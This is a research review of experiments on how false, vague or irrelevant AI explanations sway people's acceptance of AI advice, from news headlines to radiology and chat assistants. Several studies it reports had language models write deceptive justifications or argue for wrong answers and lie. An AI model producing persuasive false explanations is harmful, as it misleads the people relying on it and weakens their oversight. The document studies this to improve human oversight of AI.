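Clinicians accept wrong advice when it seems plausible, and an explanation can make it seem more plausible. Several research teams have tested this by deliberately pairing an AI's advice with false, vague or irrelevant explanations. False explanations for wrong advice led people to accept more of it, while false explanations for correct advice seem to have led people to reject some of it. Vague or irrelevant explanations had about the same effect as no explanation.

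### False verdicts on news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After rating a headline, participants saw an AI's verdict on it and could change their rating. For 289 of them, the verdict was just "This is true" or "This is false". The other 300 also read a short explanation. Everyone saw a mixture of right and wrong verdicts.

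GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's, wrote the explanations by completing the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because". It completed both for every headline, giving reasons for the wrong verdict as well as the right one. The researchers kept the most relevant and least repetitive explanations and checked them by hand.

A misleading explanation can contain true facts. In an example from Danry and colleagues, an AI supports the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis by naming two industrial processes. Vaccine makers use both, but there is no evidence that either produces significant emissions.

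The table gives the average ratings after people had seen the verdict, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| | Right verdict alone | Right verdict with explanation | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the shift in people's ratings. Adding a false explanation moved the average rating another quarter of a point, down for true headlines and up for false ones. After wrong verdicts alone, people still rated true headlines slightly higher than false ones, but after wrong verdicts with explanations they rated the false ones higher. Even then, the average rating for false headlines stayed below the midpoint of 3, so people still leaned towards disbelieving them.

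(The paper's text gives much larger effects for true headlines, a drop of 1.72 points for a wrong verdict and a further 0.72 for the explanation. Those figures are interaction terms, which have to be combined with the model's other coefficients to give the actual change.)

Another 610 people judged trivia statements, but for them the explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the wrong verdicts. Wrong verdicts alone led these participants to rate false statements at 3.48 and true ones at 2.43. People who have little idea of the answer may accept the AI's answer whether or not it gives a reason.

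Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. Ratings of false headlines changed by an average of 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. For true headlines, the changes were 0.94 and 0.54. The researchers suggest that false claims may be more novel or emotional, but a simpler explanation is that ratings had more room to move towards the wrong verdict. Someone who starts by rating a false headline at 2 can move only one point towards the right verdict but three towards the wrong one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without explanations is fairer, because both groups had equally far to move.

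Faulty logic made some of the explanations less persuasive. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, people rated it at 2.58 after a valid explanation and 2.35 after an invalid one. The wrong verdict alone produced about the same rating as the invalid explanations, so they seem to have added nothing. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46). People may need a coherent argument to believe something false but only a weak objection to doubt something true. The difference between the two kinds of headline could also be due to chance.

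People who reported more trust in the AI were easier to mislead. For each standard deviation of trust, ratings of false headlines were 0.32 points higher after a wrong verdict alone and 0.35 points higher after a wrong verdict with an explanation. These figures are so close that the explanation must have had about the same extra effect regardless of how much people trusted the AI. People who say they distrust AI may therefore still find its explanations convincing.

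In a study by Danry and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge higher believed false headlines slightly less after a wrong AI verdict, but most of this advantage disappeared when the verdict came with an explanation. For each additional standard deviation of self-rated knowledge, belief was 0.16 points lower after a wrong verdict alone and 0.05 points lower after one with an explanation. This supports a milder conclusion than the researchers', who suggest that people who think they know a subject may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so reading an explanation may have made some of them feel better informed. The researchers did not test what participants actually knew.

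### Reasons for random answers

The headline experiment measured beliefs rather than decisions. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) measured both reported trust and acceptance. They asked 162 people to help label data with SAL3, a supposed machine-learning system that answered at random. Participants judged eight cases, such as whether a person had a high risk of stroke or whether water was safe to drink. For each case, they gave an answer, saw SAL3's and then kept or changed their own.

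The researchers chose cases so that SAL3 was right on half of them, and left out any with an obvious answer. One group saw only SAL3's answers, while the other also saw reasons that a simple program had assembled from similar cases in the data. For example, SAL3 supposedly rated one woman's stroke risk as low because 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. The percentage was real, but SAL3 had not used it to produce the answer. The percentage would also mean little if most people in the data were at low risk.

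The percentages below are estimates from the paper's statistical models. The last row is for an average participant.

| | Answer alone | Answer with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the system | 54% | 76% |
| Agreed that they trusted it to do the remaining labelling alone | 39% | 56% |
| Switched to its answer after disagreeing | 37% | 56% |

Reported trust and acceptance rose together, although neither increase was justified. More than half of the people who saw reasons said they would trust a system that answered at random to finish the work alone. The effect on switching is imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from 38% to 73% in the group that saw reasons. (The paper calls switching "demonstrated trust", but it did not involve delegation.)

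Participants who saw reasons were also more confident in their final answers. The reasons seemed to have the largest effect on people who had been fairly confident in their first answer. These people switched less than 25% of the time without reasons and more than 50% of the time with them. However, the effect did not differ significantly between confidence levels.

Sadeghi and colleagues do not report results separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how much of the extra switching was overreliance. Someone who was guessing would be no less accurate on average after switching to a random answer. But someone who could get 70% of the cases right alone would get only 50% right if she always switched.

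### Vague and irrelevant reasons

SAL3's reasons at least looked relevant, whereas *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva et al., 2023) included some that were visibly poor. The study asked 300 Americans to try out an AI assistant for checking health claims. Participants rated ten claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), read the assistant's verdict and rated the claims again. The verdict was wrong for five of the ten claims.

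One group saw only the verdicts, and another also saw plausible explanations written by ChatGPT. A third group saw poor explanations, which were vague, supported a different conclusion or were about the wrong subject, such as cats when the claim was about people. The table shows averages over the ten claims.

| | Verdict alone | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the verdict | 58% | 60% | 69% |
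| Changed their mind about whether the claim was true | 24% | 25% | 35% |

Poor explanations were about as persuasive as no explanation, and plausible ones were somewhat more persuasive. The verdict alone still had the largest effect, but the experiment had no group that rated the claims twice without advice, so some people might have changed their ratings anyway.

When asked for comments, 42% of the people who saw poor explanations complained about the quality of the advice. Yet 79% of the group moved towards the verdict on one claim, so at least about half of those who complained must have done so too. They apparently disregarded the explanation but still took the verdict seriously.

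When the AI's verdict was wrong, plausible explanations misled participants more than poor explanations or none. Before seeing the verdict, most participants had the right opinion on three of the five claims the AI got wrong. Verdicts alone overturned the majority opinion on none of the three, verdicts with poor explanations on one, and verdicts with plausible explanations on all three.

Reported trust was only weakly correlated with how far people changed their ratings, and the correlation was weakest when the explanations were plausible. Averaged over the ten claims, it was about 0.30 for verdicts alone, 0.27 with poor explanations and 0.16 with plausible ones. Sergeeva and colleagues suggest that people rely on their general opinion of the system when its reasons are missing or useless, but judge a plausible explanation on its merits. This would explain part of the gap between reported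 trust and acceptance, since a user can distrust an assistant and still find its explanation convincing.

### False reasons for right answers

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice is right, because the user may learn the explanation too. *Don’t be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people, who identified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a description of each style and took a short test. They then classified 12 buildings. Three of the four groups had help from an AI whose answers were always right. Finally, everyone classified six more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

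One group saw only the AI's answers, one saw the answers with correct explanations, and one saw them with false explanations. A false explanation did not match the answer. For example, it might justify "Art Nouveau" with features typical of Art Deco.

| | No AI | Answers alone | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the first 12 buildings | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
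| Right on the last six, without AI | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

Once the AI was gone, people who had seen false explanations did about nine percentage points worse than those who had seen correct ones, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.085). Those who had seen false explanations did only two points worse than people who had seen answers without explanations, a difference of five buildings out of 240, and they did better than people who had never had the AI. False explanations may therefore have taught people less than correct ones, but there is little sign that they made people perform worse than no explanation.

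The written descriptions are better evidence that people learned faulty reasoning. A language model graded them, and the group that saw false explanations scored lowest, significantly below the group that saw answers alone (p = 0.046). Its differences from the other two groups could be due to chance.

The false explanations may also have led people to reject right answers. The AI was right about all of the first 12 buildings, so every mistake on them meant that the participant had overridden it. This happened in 14% of cases with false explanations, 12% with answers alone and 7.5% with correct explanations. Rejecting correct advice is underreliance, though Spitzer and colleagues describe the high rate of harmful overrides as a sign of overreliance.

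*Explanations considered harmful*, by Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, found clearer evidence that false reasons can discourage people from following correct advice. They distinguish explanations that contradict the advice, as in the architecture experiment, from those that support it with reasons irrelevant to the case. To study irrelevant reasons, they had 22 master's students in artificial intelligence work through 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated version of ChatGPT. It answered 13 correctly but gave irrelevant explanations for six of those.

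In one puzzle, students had to pick the word that did not belong with the others. The AI correctly chose "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers. Students solved significantly fewer puzzles when correct advice came with an irrelevant explanation instead of a sound one, and weaker students were affected more.

The AI's answers were correct, so students who made mistakes must have chosen different ones. This suggests that the irrelevant explanations made them doubt good advice. Cabitza and colleagues instead suggest that the explanations satisfied students so well that they did not check the answers, but students who accepted the AI's answers without checking would have been right. Students' confidence was not significantly lower with irrelevant explanations (p = 0.086), so they may not have noticed that the explanations were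 wrong. The two kinds of explanation were tested on different puzzles, although the researchers report that the puzzles with irrelevant explanations were easier.

A small test with clinicians also found that false reasons can make useful advice less helpful. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each recommendation. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from those a specialist panel recommended by an average of 1.14 units without the AI, 1.01 when they saw only its dose, and 0.89 when they saw its dose and explanation.

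For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling the factors and their contributions. Specialists checked that none of the false explanations happened to make medical sense. The recommended doses stayed the same, and the clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially among junior clinicians.

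This result is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes advice more persuasive, but it doesn't show what the clinicians did with the advice. He and colleagues measured the benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A lower score could mean that the doses were worse, or only that clinicians became less confident because the reasons made no sense. In the sepsis experiment, where some doctors also found the AI's reasons nonsensical, explanations made no difference to the doses.

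### Why false reasons can persuade

An AI that gives reasons may seem more competent than one that does not, whatever the reasons are. Sadeghi and colleagues expected their explanations to have this effect, and reported trust in SAL3 did rise. Cabitza and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as real ones. But when Sergeeva and colleagues measured changes of opinion, poor explanations had no clear advantage over none. Giving any reason may therefore raise reported trust more than it raises acceptance.

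There is better evidence that people judge whether a reason is plausible rather than whether it is true. Plausible explanations of health claims persuaded people more than poor ones did, and valid arguments for false headlines persuaded them more than invalid arguments did. A valid argument can still start from a false premise, and a reader may have no way to detect it.

Relying on plausibility is sensible if convincing reasons are easier to find for right answers than for wrong ones. The standard rule for updating a belief shows how much difference a reason should make:

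odds after the reason = odds before × (chance of a convincing reason if the advice is right / chance of one if it is wrong)

Suppose a user thinks a piece of advice is 60% likely to be right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. She also believes that the AI gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right advice and 45% of its wrong advice. A convincing reason should then double the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the advice is right. If accepting wrong advice would be twice as harmful as rejecting right advice, she should accept only advice that is more than 67% likely to be right, so the reason changes her decision from rejecting to accepting.

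If the AI can write equally convincing explanations for either answer, the ratio is 1 and the chance should stay at 60%. Danry et al. and Sergeeva et al. each had a language model write arguments for both sides, so their participants had good reason to change their minds only if an explanation contained facts they could confirm.

A stated reason may also direct people's attention to evidence that supports the advice. Someone who reads that a building is Art Deco because of its geometric ornament will probably look for geometric ornament and pay less attention to other features. People scored low on describing the styles after reading false explanations, which is consistent with this because they seem to have absorbed some of the features they read about. The earlier finding that an AI's misreadings of handwritten digits looked less wrong next to similar examples is also consistent with it.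 But this support is indirect, because none of these experiments measured where people looked or which evidence they considered.

Checking a reason often takes more effort than accepting it. To refute the claim about vaccines and the climate, a reader would have to find out how much those industrial processes emit. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations affect trust most when people cannot easily tell whether an answer is right. This fits their results, but all of their tasks were hard to check, so they could not compare hard tasks with easy ones. In the architecture experiment, participants could reopen the correct descriptions of the styles with one click. Spitzer and colleagues do not report how often participants did this, so it is unclear whether people fail to check even when checking is easy.

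More than one of these explanations may apply to the same decision. They also help explain why false reasons can have opposite effects. A plausible reason for a wrong answer hides the mistake, while a reason that doesn't fit a right answer gives people grounds to doubt it. The architecture experiment and the puzzles suggest that people sometimes act on that doubt.

### What participants knew

How easily an incorrect explanation misleads someone depends on what they know about the adviser and what they can compare the explanation with. The experiments differed in both respects.

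| | What participants knew about the AI | What they could check its reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | It judged whether headlines were true | Their own knowledge of the news |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | It was a labelling system still in development | Each case's data, with short descriptions of the measurements |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | It was a health-checking assistant on trial | Their own knowledge of health |
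| Spitzer and colleagues | It classified buildings | The photograph and correct descriptions of the styles |
| Cabitza and colleagues | It was right about 70% of the time | The puzzle itself |
| He and colleagues | It recommended insulin doses | The patient's record and their medical training |

The clearest increases in acceptance came from the first three experiments, where participants had little to check the reasons against. In the other three, false reasons did not help or made people do worse. Participants in those three had more to check the reasons against, but the advice tested was also right, so we can't tell which difference mattered. An experiment could separate the two by giving the same people false reasons for both right and wrong advice, on tasks that were easy to check and tasks that were hard to check.

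None of the research teams appears to have warned participants that the AI's reasons might be false. Danry and colleagues revealed the deception only at the end, as did Sergeeva and colleagues. The published procedures also include no feedback after each answer, which the primary-care experiment provided. People who use an AI regularly may discover some of its mistakes, and these experiments cannot show how persuasive they would still find its reasons.

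## When explanations help people reject wrong advice and when they do not

Researchers planted the false explanations in those experiments, whereas developers add explanations to working systems so that users can notice when the advice is wrong. The best evidence that explanations can help users do this comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland.

### Heat maps for circuit boards and chest X-rays

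Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, had 48 factory workers inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison, along with an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 flagged a possible defect. One group also saw a heat map that marked where the possible defect was. Both groups saw the same scores, so only the heat maps could explain a difference between them.

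In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. They saw a similar score, again with or without a heat map. The researchers registered their hypotheses for both experiments in advance.

The first row of the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards (or X-rays with lesions) that people caught and the share of those without defects or lesions that they passed. Someone who passed every image would score 50%.

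| | Workers, score alone | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score alone | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone scored 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays, so people with heat maps did slightly better than the AI in both experiments. They also worked as fast as people without heat maps.

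With heat maps, the factory workers followed more right predictions and overruled more wrong ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. But the second improvement rests on few images because, judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards. Workers overruled an average of 4.3 of those five errors without heat maps and 4.8 with them. The heat maps also led workers to follow about ten more right predictions. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from workers rejecting right predictions less often.

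A worker who sees only a low score knows that something may be wrong somewhere on a crowded board, but she may pass the board if she can't find the fault. A heat map shows her one spot to check, which she can compare with the same spot on the faultless board.

The radiologists also followed more right predictions with heat maps, but they overruled fewer wrong ones. The AI was again wrong on only five images, and Senoner and colleagues do not report a significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the heat maps helped radiologists catch the AI's errors. Their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, measured by d′ as for the primary-care clinicians, rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9. Among the factory workers it rose from about 2.6 to 4.1. (These are rough estimates from group averages.)

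The radiologists' accuracy improved mainly because they became more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right. They saw lesions in about 32% of lesion-free X-rays without heat maps and 23% with them. For every 100 X-rays, the heat maps led them to follow about nine more right predictions and fewer than one more wrong one. The heat maps therefore help overall unless accepting a wrong prediction does about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But a hospital that saw only the higher accuracy might mistakenly conclude that its radiologists had become better at supervising the AI.

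### Written reasons for rejecting innovation proposals

Unlike a heat map, which shows people where to look, a written explanation gives them an argument. Arguments seem to influence people more when there is no fact to look up. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who screened 48 proposals for a health challenge run by MIT Solve, which funds ventures with a social purpose. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named any criteria the proposal failed. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with recommendations alone, and with recommendations and written reasons.

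For objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts in the application, the written reasons made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI. For subjective criteria, which depended on the screener's own judgement, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The reasons affected the 72 experts about as much as the 156 other screeners.

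In a later paper on the same experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with in-depth assessments by experts. They report that both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no help, but that written reasons brought no improvement over bare recommendations. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when the recommendation was to reject. (The conference abstract gives 19%, but the working paper's abstract, reposted by the blog Ethical Psychology (2025), gives the figure in percentage points.) That figure seems to cover AI help with and without reasons, so it does not measure what the reasons added.

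The newest version of the research has a harsher finding. Written reasons led screeners to follow too many recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). A false negative here is a proposal that a screener rejected but an expert panel thought should go forward. The reasons also reduced "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly went against a flawed recommendation.

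This is nearly the reverse of what happened in the factory, although "wrong" has a weaker meaning here. Unlike a missing component on a circuit board, a proposal's quality is a matter of opinion, and the expert panel could also misjudge an unusual idea. The recorded mouse movements suggest that some screeners used the reasons to check the AI. Screeners who clicked more on its recommendations to fail a proposal on objective grounds overrode them more often, particularly when the recommendations came with written reasons. But those screeners may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

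Experts can be swayed by a good argument when a question has no clear answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, a coin toss decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's method 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This was not overreliance in the usual sense, because both methods were defensible. The agent always argued for its choice, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the recommendation.

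Other experiments with written reasons have found smaller or less certain effects. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's reasons were and found no meaningful difference in accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

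A more striking result became less certain when the researchers revised their paper. SmarterArticles, in *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself in prose and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers warned of a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised it to report that the differences between the four kinds of help they tested narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and that no single kind works best for every task.

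### Opposing effects on the same decision

An explanation can help someone notice an error, but it can also make the system seem more competent. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate these effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants classified prices with the help of an AI, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to its recommendation. The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to its right one.

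Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to accept its wrong advice. But they also thought the AI was more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people switched to right answers.

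Effects like these can cancel out. Suppose explanations help people catch ten more of every 100 AI errors, but also increase their trust, which makes them miss eight others. An experiment that compared only the totals would show a gain of two, and researchers might conclude that people had ignored the explanations. A design that kept the first effect and prevented the second would help people catch all ten.

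The experiment does not firmly establish that the effects work this way. The researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations, but not who found the AI transparent or competent. People who rated it highly may have been more willing to accept its advice for other reasons. Matschak and colleagues also argue that people pass responsibility to an AI partly because each decision has little consequence for them. A doctor who is accountable for a diagnosis may be less likely to pass on that responsibility.

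An explanation can also make people suspicious without making them more accurate. *When Should Humans Override AI?* (McCombs School of Business) describes a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues in which some explanations emphasised gender and others emphasised task-relevant factors. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation emphasised gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. Counting only how often people rejected the AI's advice would have made this look like better oversight.

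Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses using features that dermatologists look for. Compared with AI advice alone, the explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

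Chanda and colleagues designed these explanations to overcome a weakness of heat maps, which show where in an image a system found something relevant but not what it found. A dermatologist may see a suspicious feature in the highlighted area and assume that the AI relied on it, when the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark. The new explanations remove that ambiguity by naming the feature, but they did not lead to better diagnoses.

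### How typical these results are

Pooled evidence suggests that the factory result is unusual. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people chose between fixed options. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people without any help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice alone (7,706 participants).

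Even that small gain may be an overestimate, because Haag found larger effects in studies whose methods carried a higher risk of bias. It made no significant difference whether explanations listed weighted factors, gave similar examples, or described what would have changed the AI's answer. This fits the mushroom experiments, where no single type of explanation stood out as misleading.

An average gain across studies cannot show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. A small average gain could come from modest benefits in every task, or from large benefits in some tasks and harm in others. People may also become more accurate only because they follow more correct advice, as the radiologists did.

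Studies of clinicians show the same mixture. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed with AI. Performance improved in five, worsened in two and did not change in six, as in the melanoma study. These counts give small and large studies equal weight, though, and some of the six that found no change may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

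Three of the studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians accept more wrong advice. Two of those three are also among the five in which overall performance improved. So the radiology experiment is not the only one in which accuracy rose while people caught no more errors. This can easily happen when an AI is right most of the time, because people then have many more chances to benefit from agreeing with it than to be harmed.

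Explanations had equally mixed effects on clinicians' trust and related attitudes, raising them in four studies, lowering them in three and having no effect in three. Some of the decreases were desirable because they occurred when the explanation accompanied wrong advice. Only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, so most could not show whether a change in trust led to better decisions.

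### Whether users can check the explanation

These results fit together if explanations help when users can compare them with something visible and know enough to do so, and otherwise mainly persuade users to accept the advice. People may also weigh the effort of checking an explanation. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, from Stanford HAI, describes a reading test in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task, so people accepted the AI's answer. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

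The factory experiment fits this account well, since looking at one marked spot is much easier than searching a whole board. The innovation experiment also does, since reasons increased acceptance only for subjective criteria, which nobody could look up.

An experiment on hiring fits this account badly. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people interested in personnel selection to score six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI, which was 40% too low for three of the applicants. Half of the participants also saw an explanation of each score.

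Participants moved further from the AI's scores when those scores were wrong, so they noticed a problem. But those who saw explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. Explanations made little difference when the scores were right. The researchers had expected explanations to make errors easier to spot, and participants could check the scores against the CVs. All the wrong scores were too low, so the experiment does not show whether explanations would also make people stay closer to scores that were too high.

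| Task | Who decided | What they could check the explanation against | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Factory workers | Picture of a faultless board | More wrong advice rejected |
| Circuit boards | Online workers | Picture of a faultless board | Higher accuracy |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists | The X-ray | Higher accuracy, but no more wrong advice rejected |
| Skin lesions | Dermatologists | Image of the lesion | No gain in accuracy |
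| Proposals, objective criteria | Experts and others | The application | No clear change in acceptance |
| Proposals, subjective criteria | Experts and others | Their own judgement | More advice accepted |
| Job applicants | People interested in hiring | The CV | Wrong scores had more influence |

Knowledge of the task seems to matter less than the account suggests. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory experiment with online workers who had never inspected circuit boards, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7. The online workers could probably learn most of what they needed from the picture of a faultless board. Explanations did not help radiologists reject more wrong advice or make dermatologists more accurate, even though both groups had years of training and a clear image to examine.

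These cases better fit a narrower account, in which explanations help people catch errors when looking at the evidence settles the question. If a heat map marks an empty space on a circuit board, the picture of the faultless board shows whether a component belongs there. If it marks a faint shadow on an X-ray, the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. An AI might also explain a low suitability score by pointing to an applicant's short work experience. The CV can confirm that the experience is short, but not how many points the AI should deduct for it. Confirming the reason may then make the score seem better founded than it is.

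A weakness of this account is that it was easy to construct once the results were known, since almost any explanation that failed to help could then be classed as one that the evidence did not settle. A fair test would give inspectors the same heat maps with and without the picture of the faultless board, and include many more than five wrong predictions. If they caught as many errors without the picture as with it, the account would be wrong.

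### Whether people read the explanations

An explanation can help people check advice only if they read it, and many apparently do not. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who did the same task as in the student-records experiment. They gave one answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and a final answer afterwards. Some saw no explanation, while others saw highlighted data, a bar chart or a written text.

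In one of the later cases, the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

Despite these figures, participants appear to have paid some attention to the explanations. Compared with a suggestion alone, highlighted data nearly doubled the time they took over their final answer, and a written text roughly quadrupled it. The hidden instruction was also an unusually hard test. It appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read further. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

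Spending more time on an explanation was not associated with better decisions. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, while those that took more than 20 seconds were right 66.8% of the time. People may have hesitated longer over cases where the AI disagreed with them.

If people often skim explanations, a finding of "no effect" may mean either that the explanation was useless or that few people read it. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study of skin-lesion diagnosis in which medical professionals mostly ignored the explanations. In such a study, rewriting the explanation would change little, but making it quicker to take in might help. Few experiments record reading time or eye movements, so designers usually cannot tell which problem to fix.

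Skimming an explanation may raise people's trust without helping them find a mistake. In an experiment by Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as real ones.

People also read explanations least when the AI agrees with them. Participants in the student-records study spent about 46% less time on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. Agreement is usually a good sign, but sometimes the person and the AI have made the same mistake. A flaw in the AI's explanation could then be the person's only warning, and it is likely to go unread.

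## Chat assistants that argue for wrong answers

People can skip an explanation shown beside advice, but in a chat they can question the reasons and raise objections. Doing so might expose a weak argument or let the assistant make a stronger one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an assistant that often argued for the wrong answer.

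### Thirty questions and five conversations

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and the 123 students in Experiment 1 got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

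Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was the language model GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and usually GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. These conversations covered questions the participant had felt sure about, and the model disagreed with the participant on two of them. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants could talk for up to five minutes, but the students in Experiment 1 took just over one minute on average.

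### What feedback changed

Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how often they adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

| | Average confidence in first answer | Assistant right on fifth question | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 21% | About half the time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
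| Experiment 2, no feedback | 23% | About half the time | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 95% | Never | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 95% | Never | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4, feedback | 90% | About half the time | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Experiment 3 gives the clearest evidence on feedback because the researchers randomly chose which of its 420 students would be told the right answers. With feedback, students adopted the answer of a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and that of an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so these students showed no sign of having learned which assistant to believe.

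However, every assistant in Experiment 3 argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, including those that had been right until then, so the 67% is a rate of overreliance. Averaged over the two kinds of assistant, students accepted the wrong answer 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without it, because feedback made them warier of the bad assistants but more easily misled by the good ones. Feedback should still help over many decisions, since a good assistant is seldom wrong, but people cannot tell from its record when it will next make a mistake.

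Acceptance was high at first and fell when people saw errors. In Experiment 1, when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with students, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For the assistant that was right half the time, acceptance fell from 77% to 54%.

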